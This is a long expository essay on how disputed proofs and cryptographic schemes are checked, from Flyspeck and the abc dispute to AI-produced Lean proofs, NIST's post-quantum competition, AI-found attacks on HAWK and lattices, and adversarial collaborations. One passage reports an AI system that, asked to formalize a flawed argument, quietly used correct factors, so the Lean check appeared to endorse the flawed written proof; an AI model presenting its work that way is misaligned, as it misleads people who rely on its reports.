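In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal-sized balls fills more than about 74% of space, the share filled by a grocer's pile of oranges. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof that he had completed with his student Samuel Ferguson. It ran to some 300 pages and depended on about three gigabytes of computer programs and data.

The *Annals* appointed a panel of 12 referees, who held a seminar on the proof. After about four years, the panel reported that it was 99% certain the proof was correct, but that it could not certify all the computer calculations and was too exhausted to continue. The journal published the paper in 2005. The panel's remaining doubt did not concern any particular step, so Hales had no specific objection to answer.

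He had already started a project called Flyspeck in 2003 to produce a formal proof, and estimated it would take about 20 years of work. He and his collaborators rewrote the argument for proof assistants, programs that accept a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. Along the way they published a list of corrections to the original proof, but the theorem stood. They finished in August 2014, after eleven years, which is more effort than most theorems would justify to remove a doubt of 1%.

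### A specific objection without agreement

In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers, totaling more than 500 pages, claiming to prove the abc conjecture. The conjecture concerns positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* that have no common factor and satisfy *a* + *b* = *c*. If *r* is the product of the different primes that divide *a*, *b* or *c*, the conjecture states that, for any fixed exponent above 1, *c* is larger than *r* raised to that exponent in only finitely many cases. Mochizuki's argument rested on a theory that he had developed largely alone and that few other people could follow.

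The German mathematicians Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week discussing the proof with him in Kyoto in March 2018. Their report located the problem in the proof of Corollary 3.12 in the third paper. That argument compares quantities measured in several copies of the same structure. Scholze and Stix argued that anyone who matches up the copies consistently has to include scaling factors, which make the inequality vacuous. They thought no small change could fix the proof.

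Mochizuki replied that Scholze and Stix had treated as identical some copies that his theory has to keep distinct, and so had refuted their own simplified version of his argument. They maintained that their simplification left out nothing the proof used. Their objection was as specific as Katz's, but here the two sides disagreed about whether it applied to the proof.

In 2021 a journal published by Mochizuki's own institute printed the papers. He was the journal's chief editor, but a separate committee made the decision without him. Supporters could cite years of refereeing and several mathematicians who had studied the theory closely and accepted it, while critics could reply that the published version still did not adequately explain the disputed step. Formalizing the proof of Corollary 3.12 would show whether it follows, but someone would first have to spell out how the copies are related,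 which is the point in dispute.

### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

In December 2020 Scholze asked for someone to check one of his own proofs. He and Dustin Clausen were rebuilding part of mathematical analysis on new foundations, and the project depended on a theorem about objects called liquid vector spaces. He wrote that being 99.9% sure was not enough for a theorem that important, and he named the technical result at its centre as the part to check.

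A group led by Johan Commelin took up the challenge in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs. They worked from a public outline, called a blueprint, which stated each definition and intermediate result in ordinary mathematical language and linked it to the corresponding code. A diagram showed how the results depended on each other and which were finished, so volunteers could prove one small result without understanding the whole theorem. Scholze answered questions when the written proof was too brief.

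The group took about six months to check the part Scholze doubted and finished the full theorem in July 2022. His proof was correct apart from small imprecisions, and he said the project had taught him what made the proof work. It helped that Scholze wanted the check and could say where he was unsure. A referee who receives 300 pages without such a hint has to spread their attention over all of them.

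### What a formal proof does not check

A proof assistant checks that a conclusion follows, but not that it is the conclusion the author intended. If an error in the definition of a packing made the conditions impossible to meet, any statement about every packing would be true but worthless. Lean also has conventions that can mislead a newcomer. For example, dividing by zero gives zero, and so does subtracting 5 from 3 if both are natural numbers. As Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) points out, people still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is equivalent to what mathematicians set out to prove.

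The program also doesn't check a written proof that accompanies the code. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked an AI system to put into Lean a flawed argument for a true theorem, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The argument wrongly factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which gives −1 instead of 1 at *x* = 0. The system used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and produced a valid formal proof. Anyone who took the Lean check as approval of the written argument would have been misled.

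An AI system that revises its code until Lean accepts it can replace a bad argument with a good one. The revision counts as a success, even though the written proof still contains the mistake.

### The Navier–Stokes proof and its translation

The difference between code and text became important in September 2026, when OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The problem is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars each. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find a proof that this can happen, and another system took 17 more hours to formalize it in Lean. The proof covers the versions of the problem in which a smooth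 outside force drives the fluid. Most people who discuss the problem mean the versions without such a force, as *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes.

Bastounis and his co-authors compared the written proof with the Lean code and found that they differ. One estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest result in Lean needs five, so the Lean result is weaker. For another estimate, the code proves a different bound by a different method. They claim only that the formal proof doesn't show the written one to be right, not that the written one is wrong.

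Hansen thinks the mismatch is unlikely to be fatal and that the code does reflect a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI told the newspaper that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem is well supported, but a mathematician who wants to reuse an estimate from the mathematical paper still has to check it by hand.

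### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an unreleased model given about 4,000 problems, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a formal proof in Lean.

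OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a single sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, so the three failures were not independent. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said it found the problem in an internal audit, while Infobae credits outside experts. The company also revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases to repair proofs or correct claims.

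These 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the total, but that figure doesn't estimate the error rate, because nobody has reported checking every manuscript or a random sample. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 in his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one of those had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

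Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the formally verified manuscripts first. That would have required little of the company, and readers would have known which results only needed their statements checked. In an earlier release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI staff helped formalize the proofs and took responsibility for their correctness. In October, OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors.

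### How outsiders certified a proof nobody had read

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked on it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page note, in which he admitted that he had not yet mastered parts of the argument.

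The volunteers who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified the proof a day later. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out the four things they checked:

1. The statement was the one already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had examined carefully.
2. The code compiled without errors, and dozens of people reported the same outcome.
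3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved matched the Mathlib statement exactly.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

Lean has had bugs, but different versions of the checker are unlikely to share one, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. Their independence is therefore easier to defend than that of referees with the same training. The volunteers also avoided the hardest part of their job, because mathematicians had agreed on the formal statement before anyone had proved it.

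Outsiders have been able to check less of some other claims. In October, OpenAI announced a proof of the first half of another Clay problem, on the equations behind much of particle physics. A committee of five outside physicists confirmed in November that the formal statement matched the problem. But they said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written version, which OpenAI had not released, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

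On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also posted a 79-page paper on Navier–Stokes without an outside force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported in late November that the proof depended on a numerical certificate the two had not yet released, and that nobody outside the team had reported checking the formal statement.

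### Whether refereeing or formalization is the bottleneck

Formalization used to be much slower than refereeing. Cook (2026) notes in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that it was excruciatingly tedious until very recently. Flyspeck took eleven years and the Liquid Tensor Experiment about a year and a half, but OpenAI reports 17 hours for Navier–Stokes. It is still too early to call formalization easy, because these projects differ in more than speed and OpenAI did not formalize most of its October results.

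People who can referee AI-written proofs now appear to be scarcer than the computing needed to produce them. An average result in the October release took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Suppose each of the 372 families has one main result, so that about 156 have a formal proof and 216 do not. If a specialist needs ten working days to referee a proof and one day to check a formal statement, refereeing the 216 proofs would take 2,160 working days, while checking the 156 formal statements would take 156. These times are invented, but the gap would remain large even if refereeing were three times as fast. When manuscripts arrive faster than people can read them, the backlog grows, as it does for code, and formalizing the remaining proofs would shorten it considerably.

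A formal check doesn't explain a proof, though. Mathematicians who spoke to NPR believed the 166-page Navier–Stokes manuscript was technically correct but had learned little from it. "The paper is not written for humans," said Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). A referee who works through a proof has to understand at least part of it, and can tell the author where the explanation fails. A formal check can certify the result without anyone doing this work, but someone still has to do it before others can use the ideas.

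The Clay institute's prize rules allow for this slower work. A solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. On 22 November, the day after the Lean volunteers certified Alpöge's proof, the institute's website still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

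## Inviting public attacks on a fixed timetable

Nobody has proved that the encryption in everyday use is secure. Designers can often prove that breaking a scheme is at least as hard as solving some mathematical problem, but they have to assume that the problem is hard. Their main evidence for that assumption comes from cryptanalysis, the search for ways to break schemes. If many capable people have tried for years to break a scheme and failed, it is probably safe to use.

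The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organizes this search as a competition. Designers submit schemes, anyone may attack them in public, and NIST narrows the field in rounds until it chooses one or more to standardize. Unlike a private red team, these attackers are volunteers, and some have a rival entry. NIST chose the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which protects much of the world's data, from 15 candidates and adopted it in 2001. From 2007 to 2012 it ran a competition for SHA-3, a function that turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. In 2016 it asked for "post-quantum" schemes, meant to withstand quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could break most of the methods now used to agree on keys and sign messages.

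### From the call to the standard

Suppose the comet probe must obey only genuine commands. Ground control attaches a digital signature to each command, using a secret key, and the probe checks it with a matching public key. A team that has invented a new signature scheme would take it through these steps:

1. NIST publishes a call that sets out what it wants, the minimum security levels and a deadline.
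2. The team submits a complete specification, with code and an argument for the scheme's security.
3. NIST posts every complete submission, and anyone can publish attacks or comment on a public mailing list.
4. At the end of the round, NIST selects a smaller field and publishes a report giving its reasons.
5. The remaining teams may submit changes, known as "tweaks", and another round begins.
6. When NIST has chosen a scheme, it drafts a standard, invites comments and publishes the final version.

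NIST is now inviting public attacks on signature schemes that could supplement the ones it has already standardized. It published the call in September 2022, received 50 submissions by the June 2023 deadline and accepted 40, according to the PKI Consortium's *Update on the NIST standardization of additional signature schemes* (2025). NIST kept 14 in October 2024, and its *Announcement of the Onarmp Round 2 Candidates* (2024) estimated that the second round would last 12 to 18 months. In May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation, NIST advanced nine schemes to the third round and allowed about two years for it (*Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026). Alagic, Bros and colleagues (2026) set out the criteria and the selection in a public report, IR 8610.

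Attackers know from these dates how long they have to influence a decision. In December 2025, Liu (2025) told the mailing list on NIST's behalf that the round would end sometime in 2026, and encouraged people to attack the schemes and look for errors in the specifications and security proofs (*reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*). Few authors in other fields have someone publicly request objections to their work while there is still time to act on them.

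The procedure is slow even when it runs on schedule. NIST's *HQC Announced as a 4th Round Selection* reports that NIST chose an encryption scheme from the 2016 call. After four rounds, NIST still expected to take about two years to draft the standard, collect comments and publish it.

### Why people can agree that a scheme is broken

NIST's 2016 call set a minimum that anyone could use to judge an attack. Breaking a submission had to take at least as much computing as finding a 128-bit AES key by trying every possibility. NIST estimated that this search would take 2¹⁴³ elementary operations (gates) on an ordinary computer, or about 33,000 (2¹⁵) for each of the 2¹²⁸ possible keys. Every team also had to state what its scheme would prevent, such as someone forging a signature without the secret key.

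An attacker can therefore raise a hard-to-dismiss objection by showing that a particular attack defeats the stated promise and takes less computation than the stated minimum. Often the attacker can carry out the attack, so nobody needs to estimate the computation required. Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, lists every such break he could find among the first-round submissions. Attackers could forge signatures for one scheme, WalnutDSA, in under a second, and the attack on another, SRTPI, ran faster than the legitimate user's software.

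Disputes arise when an estimate falls close to the minimum. The designers of Kyber, which NIST later standardized as ML-KEM, estimated that an attack on its smallest version would take 2¹⁵¹ gates, but they thought the figure could be wrong by a factor of up to 2¹⁶ in either direction, so the true number could be below the minimum of 2¹⁴³. The estimate also depends on how much work reading computer memory counts as. NIST later reckoned that memory added "something like 20 to 40 bits of security", which multiplies the work by between a million and a trillion. Bernstein complains that NIST never clearly defined how it counted.

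Some objections turn out to be unsupported. According to Bernstein, NIST itself claimed there was an attack on a submission called pqNTRUSign, then admitted it had no concrete one. The claim was at least specific enough that others could ask to see the attack.

### What surviving a round is worth

Bernstein wanted to know how much safer a scheme is once it has survived public review. He counted how many of the 69 complete submissions that NIST posted in 2017 had been broken by November 2023, almost five years after the first round ended. He did the same for the submissions still unbroken when that round ended, and for those NIST selected for round two.

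| Submissions | Number | Broken by November 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All first-round submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Unbroken when round one ended | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Unbroken, and selected for round two | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| Unbroken, but dropped by NIST | 20 | 2 | 10% |

NIST listed 26 candidates for round two. Bernstein's count differs because some teams had merged their schemes and he treated two of the candidates as new designs.

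During round one, attackers broke 21 (64%) of the 33 submissions now known to be flawed. But 12 of the 48 survivors were broken later, so surviving a year or so of attacks by specialists is weak evidence that a scheme is secure. Bernstein tested the more hopeful view that at least 90% of survivors would be secure because attacks don't take long to develop. If each survivor had a 10% chance of being flawed, independently of the others, the chance of 12 or more failures would be about 1 in 450.

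The schemes NIST kept failed more often than the ones it dropped. Bernstein calculates that choosing 28 schemes to keep at random would produce such a result less than 1% of the time. That figure also accounts for the chance that so few schemes would fail in total. Given the 12 failures, a random choice of 28 would include at least ten of them about 4% of the time.

The schemes did not fail independently, either. As Bernstein points out, four of those NIST selected used the same kind of mathematics and were broken together. Two others had merged into one candidate, and a single attack broke it. If we count each of these groups as one scheme, six of the 24 that NIST kept were broken, as were two of the 20 that it dropped. A random choice would do at least as badly about 19% of the time. This makes it hard to argue that NIST chose worse than chance, though there is no sign that it chose better.

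Bernstein offers two explanations for the pattern and notes that both could be true. NIST may have favoured fast schemes, which may tend to be less secure. Or attackers may have concentrated on the schemes NIST selected, so that the dropped ones look safer only because fewer people have studied them. He has some evidence that the second explanation is not enough on its own, since several dropped schemes closely resembled selected ones and an attack on one would often have worked on the other.

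It is hard to choose between these explanations because NIST published little about its reasons. In its report on the first round, NIST described the schemes it kept, but did not explain how it weighed their features and did not cover the schemes it dropped. By Bernstein's count, NIST dropped 17 unbroken schemes without a public explanation.

He also warns repeatedly that the true failure rates could be much higher. He counted only published attacks, and treated a scheme as unbroken whenever it was unclear how much computation an attack would take. But he looked only at the smallest version of each scheme as first submitted, and teams could later repair or enlarge their schemes. The results also come from one competition. For another, AES, he had earlier estimated that attackers broke about a third of the 15 candidates within a year.

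Bernstein had a stake in the outcome, since he had helped design several submissions and had gone to court for NIST's records. But readers can check his count, because he names the attack behind each break and attaches his data.

Dropping a sound scheme, a false stop, does less harm here than in most kinds of review. Of the 20 schemes that were unbroken when NIST dropped them, 18 were still unbroken in 2023. Their designers lost years of work, but users could still get a standard from another team. A bridge authority that rejects a sound design does not have as many alternatives.

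### Rainbow and SIKE

Two of the failures came very late. Rainbow, a signature scheme, had reached the third round as a finalist when Ward Beullens published an attack in February 2022 that recovered a secret key in an average of 53 hours on an ordinary laptop. NIST announced its first choices for standardization that July and could otherwise have picked Rainbow.

At the same time, NIST sent another scheme, SIKE, to a fourth round for further study. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru showed they could break its smallest version in about ten minutes on a single processor core. Other researchers later broke a much larger version in 11 seconds. Both schemes had been open to public attack since 2017, and researchers broke them using ordinary computers.

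NIST replied that the process had worked, because public review had exposed the flaws before either scheme became a standard. NIST had also been cautious enough to ask for more study of SIKE. But the reply would have been just as true if the attacks had come a week before the final decision, so it gives little idea of how many flaws remain. A list that leaves out broken schemes has no known failures when NIST publishes it, so Bernstein studied the 2019 selection, which attackers had had almost five years to test.

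### How HAWK fell

HAWK was one of the nine signature schemes that NIST advanced in May 2026. Its security depends on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. NIST had doubts about HAWK from the start of the round. A participant in the forum thread *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) quotes NIST's warning that HAWK and another candidate, SQIsign, relied on "relatively novel security assumptions" that people needed to understand better.

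On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found a much faster attack on HAWK. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 in computing charges. The researcher in charge, who knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, mostly just managed the project. The table gives Anthropic's estimates of the computation an attack requires, including two that The Hacker News took from Anthropic's message to NIST's forum.

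| Version | Purpose | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | A small version for attackers to practise on | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ |
| HAWK-512 | Use at the lower security level | 2¹⁵⁰ gates | 2¹⁰⁸ gates |
| HAWK-1024 | Use at the higher security level | 2²⁸⁸ gates | 2¹⁸² gates |

Nobody could carry out 2¹⁰⁸ operations today, so HAWK-512 was still secure in practice. But the required minimum was 2¹⁴³, and HAWK-512 now fell short by a factor of more than 30 billion. Because the call had set that minimum in advance, nobody had to decide whether an impractical attack should count.

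When designers publish a small version for practice, others can settle an objection by running a program. Anthropic's program takes an expected three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server to recover a working key for HAWK-256, the small practice version. It then signs a message with the key and confirms that NIST's own software accepts the signature. The same day, Anthropic announced an attack on a weakened form of AES, with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten, that requires far too much computation to run in full. The model found that attack in about a week, but two researchers spent nearly a month becoming confident that it was right.

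HAWK appears to have survived nearly three years of expert review, rather than the two that Anthropic and many press reports stressed. NIST accepted it in mid-2023, and the two rounds it survived lasted until May 2026. But we can't tell from the length of the review how many people examined HAWK, or how closely. Two mathematicians, Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles, had already shown that a certain kind of hidden symmetry would make the scheme easier to attack, and the model found such a symmetry.

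HAWK's authors withdrew it the day after the announcement. According to the vendor blog qtonicquantum, only about 17 hours passed, but the authors had known about the attack since June, when Anthropic shared it with them privately, so they had time to check the mathematics before answering in public. At the end of July, The Hacker News had found no independent reproduction of the attack, but the withdrawal is still good evidence that it works, because nobody had more reason than the authors to find a mistake in it.

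Larger keys could have repaired HAWK, but ITWeb reports that the possible repairs would have left it too large or slow to compete. NIST had said that any new lattice signature would have to perform significantly better than the two it had already chosen, or offer substantial extra security. Larger keys would have removed HAWK's advantage, so there was little left to dispute. NIST has since marked HAWK as withdrawn, according to Encryption Consulting.

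Searching each of the nine candidates once would have cost $900,000 at $100,000 a search, which is little for a standard that may protect data for decades. But the $100,000 figure comes from a search that succeeded. If a search finds nothing, the scheme may be sound or the model may have missed the flaw. Someone also has to check any attack the model reports. Anthropic predicts that academic cryptographers will soon struggle to keep up with this checking, as security teams already do with the software bugs that AI models find.

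### An attack on finished standards

People keep attacking the winning designs after a competition ends. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results from Claude models it had not released. The main paper describes a quantum attack on some of the problems behind ML-KEM, which sets up shared keys, and ML-DSA, which signs messages. NIST had finished both standards in 2024. The papers came with machine-checked proofs, according to Anews' *Anthropics AI finds weak spot in future encryption* (2026).

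Bernstein noted in 2023 that none of the breaks in this contest for quantum-resistant schemes was a quantum attack. He suggested that NIST's rules might be part of the reason. An attack counted as a break if it needed fewer than 2¹²⁸ ordinary operations or fewer than about 2⁶⁴ quantum ones, and for almost every scheme the known attacks were closer to the first threshold. Attackers therefore had less reason to work on quantum attacks. Minimum security levels make it possible to recognize a break, but they also influence which kinds of attack people work on.

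Both standards use structured lattices, whose repeating algebraic pattern makes them efficient but may help an attacker. The new attack becomes useful only as the blocks in this pattern grow. For a fixed number of blocks of size *n*, it takes roughly 2 to the power *c*(log₂ *n*)² steps, where *c* depends on the number of blocks. In the best earlier attacks, the exponent grows roughly in proportion to *n*. Doubling *n* from 256 to 512 roughly doubles that exponent, but raises the new attack's exponent by only about 27% (from 64*c* to 81*c*).

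For large enough blocks, the new attack must be faster than the older ones. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 and reach higher security by adding blocks, which increases *c*. At that block size, according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the smallest versions of the standards. The older attacks need vastly less computation, though still far more than anyone can perform.

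The group is made up of 21 cryptographers, several of whom had received the results from Anthropic on 16 November. They used AI models to help optimize the attack before estimating the computing resources it needs, so their estimate is for a stronger version than the one they received. They expect further improvements soon, and say the key question is whether these will make the standards in use easier to break. Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, though it still considers the two standards among the strongest available. Its other papers strengthen the case for unstructured lattices, which are less efficient.

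The two weeks of private review gave the cryptographers time to prepare an answer, but rumours started before they published it. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that one researcher wrote on Friday about a coming breakthrough, and that an Anthropic engineer linked to the group's website on Sunday. Until the papers appeared on Monday, people speculated that deployed systems were in danger. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, later asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle", according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026).

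When the attack on HAWK was published, HAWK's designers had an official forum and a round in progress. For the finished standards, a newly formed group had to publish the first outside assessment, and NIST (2026) issued a statement three days later. Bill Wright, an executive at the technology company Everpure, told MeriTalk that the US government needs a formal process for handling cryptographic weaknesses found with AI.

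US agencies must move their most important systems to post-quantum methods for setting up keys by the end of 2030, and for signatures by the end of 2031. Stopping that work in response to the new attack could have done more harm than the attack itself, because agencies would have kept using older systems that a quantum computer could break with far less effort than the new attack requires. The review group therefore recommended continuing, with the highest security level each application can support. It also encouraged hybrids, which combine schemes built on different mathematics so that data stays safe if one of them fails. Google and Cloudflare used hybrids when they tested SIKE on web traffic in 2019, three years before it was broken.

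The group also asked AI companies to report which systems they attacked without success, what they tried and how much effort they spent. Cryptographers rarely publish failed attacks, so outsiders usually know only how long a scheme has survived. NIST could use these reports to distinguish schemes that have withstood determined attacks from those that few people have tried to break.

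## Pairing an objection with a test

Cryptographers can settle many objections by comparing the resources an attack needs with a published minimum. Most reviewers have no such minimum. A colleague who says the comet probe's parachute "will not work" may be right, but the team can't tell from that remark what to check or when the argument is over.

### From a complaint to a test

A reviewer can make the objection testable by writing down the following:

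1. **The step that fails.** In the cold of space, the parachute's lines will become too stiff for the canopy to open in time.
2. **What people would observe.** A parachute chilled to the same temperature will take more than two seconds to open, when the landing plan allows one.
3. **The cheapest test.** The team could chill a whole parachute and fire it in a wind tunnel, but bending a few metres of cold line might be enough.
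4. **The result that closes the matter.** If the cold line is less than twice as stiff as a warm one, the reviewer withdraws the objection. If it is more than three times as stiff, the team changes the material. In between, the team pays for the wind tunnel.

The hardest part of making an objection to a proof testable is often identifying the doubtful step. Nick Katz identified one when he questioned Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but the panel that was 99% certain of the proof of the Kepler conjecture did not say which step it doubted.

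People are more likely to skip the last item. Without it, an author who dislikes the result can complain that the line cooled too quickly, and a disappointed reviewer can ask for a colder test. Either complaint might be fair, but each person could have raised theirs before seeing the result. The middle range is there because stiffness is only an indirect measure of opening time.

### When a test is worth its cost

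Suppose the objection has a 20% chance of being right. If it is right and the team ignores it, the team loses 20 weeks. Changing the design now takes six weeks, and a decisive test takes one.

| Response | Cost if the objection is right | Cost if it is wrong | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 20 weeks | 0 | 4 weeks |
| Fix the design at once | 6 weeks | 6 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Test, then fix if necessary | 7 weeks | 1 week | 2.2 weeks |

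Testing first takes the least expected time because the team makes the fix only when the objection is right. Let *p* be the chance that the objection is right, *L* the time lost by ignoring a real fault, *F* the time the fix takes and *T* the time the test takes. The expected time is *pL* for ignoring the objection, *F* for fixing at once and *T* + *pF* for testing first. Testing is better than ignoring when *T* is less than *p*(*L* − *F*), which is 2.8 weeks here, and better than fixing at once when *T* is less than (1 − *p*)*F*, which is 4.8 weeks.

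The team doesn't need to know whether the objection has exactly a 20% chance of being right, because a one-week test gives the shortest expected delay for any chance between about 7% and 83%. If the author thinks the chance is 10% and the reviewer thinks it is 70%, they disagree widely about the parachute, but both should want the test. By the author's estimate, the expected delay is 1.6 weeks with the test and 2 weeks if the team ignores the objection. By the reviewer's estimate, it is 5.2 weeks with the test and 6 weeks if the team fixes the design without testing.

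### Slow and unreliable tests

If the whole project stops until the result arrives, the wait counts as lost time. A test that stops work for three weeks has an expected loss of 4.2 weeks, slightly more than ignoring the objection.

The team may do better to keep working while it waits for the test result. Suppose the test takes one week of work but the result arrives ten weeks later, when the fix would take 12 weeks instead of six. The expected work is then 3.4 weeks (1 + 0.2 × 12), which is still less than if the team ignored the objection. The advantage disappears if the delay lengthens the fix to 15 weeks.

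A test can also give the wrong answer. Suppose it detects 80% of real faults and raises a false alarm on 10% of sound designs. The team will sometimes miss a real fault and sometimes fix a design that had none, so the expected cost rises to 3.24 weeks:

1 + 0.2 × (0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 20) + 0.8 × 0.1 × 6 = 3.24

With 70% detection and 20% false alarms, the team loses exactly 4 weeks on average, so the test gains nothing. Missed faults matter more when each one wastes more time. If ignoring a real fault lost the team 200 weeks, relying on even the better of these two tests would lose 10.4 weeks on average, so the team should skip the test and spend six weeks on the fix.

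Some tests can't change the decision. With 50% detection and 40% false alarms, an alarm raises the chance of a fault only from 20% to 24%. At the original stakes, fixing without further evidence makes sense only if that chance exceeds 30% (6 ÷ 20), so the team would ignore the objection whatever the test showed. Before running a test, the author and reviewer can each say what they would do after each result. If the answers are all the same, they can skip the test and save the week. They can also try the test on a line they already know is too stiff to see whether it detects the fault, as registered reports do with outcome-neutral checks.

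### Opponents who design the test together

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together, usually with a neutral arbiter. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports one on a famous error. People read about Linda, an outspoken woman who cared about social justice as a student. Most then judged her more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

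Daniel Kahneman thought people were judging how closely Linda resembled a stereotype. Ralph Hertwig thought that when researchers asked for numbers of women instead of probabilities, some people read "bank tellers and feminists" as both groups added together. He proposed the clearer wording "and are" and predicted that the error would vanish, but Kahneman expected it to persist. Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, collected the data from separate groups, each of which estimated how many of 100 women like Linda fitted one of the descriptions.

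| Experiment | Other items on the form | "Bank tellers" | With "and" | With "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, designed jointly | One | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Second, proposed by Hertwig | None | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Third, proposed by Kahneman | Five, ranked before estimating | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

The first experiment supported Kahneman's view. Hertwig suspected that the extra item had affected the answers, and when they removed it, the error disappeared, as he had predicted. Kahneman, who called this "a complete surprise", then proposed adding more items for comparison, and the error returned. Hertwig conceded that ambiguous wording was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman conceded that people do not rely on the stereotype in some conditions. They still disagreed about why the extra items mattered.

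The article recommends a procedure in which each side says in advance which results would change its mind and how it would interpret unexpected ones. The arbiter records these answers, controls the data, and may publish with one side if the other stops cooperating. Both sides should accept that the first study will be inconclusive, and each may propose only one more. That limit is as useful as the test, because a disappointed researcher can nearly always think of another experiment.

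The three thought their method was new, but Edwin Locke told them that he, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had already done something similar, as the journal's *Erratum* (2001) acknowledges. A later preregistered replication with 1,032 participants, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, found evidence against the ambiguity explanation.

Settling an objection this way takes a lot of effort. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports a survey of 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such projects. Most found them harder than ordinary research. They rarely abandoned their original theories, but they often came away with a more nuanced understanding of the problem. All the projects had finished or nearly finished, so the survey can't measure how often opponents give up.

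### Two theories of consciousness

The Cogitate Consortium ran a much larger adversarial collaboration on two theories of consciousness. Global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT) holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it across a wide network, in which the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is especially important. Integrated information theory (IIT) identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself, and places that network mainly at the back of the brain.

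The project began in 2018, according to Scientific American. Supporters of both theories agreed on predictions and on criteria for passing or failing, and Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan as *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. Researchers with no stake in either theory collected and analysed the data. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) published the results in *Nature* as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

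The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The researchers scanned 120 of them with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) and recorded the brain's magnetic fields in another 102. The remaining 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls.

| Question | IIT's prediction | GNWT's prediction | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
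| Where is information about the image? | Mostly at the back | The front is necessary too | Both areas carried its category, but only the back clearly carried its orientation |
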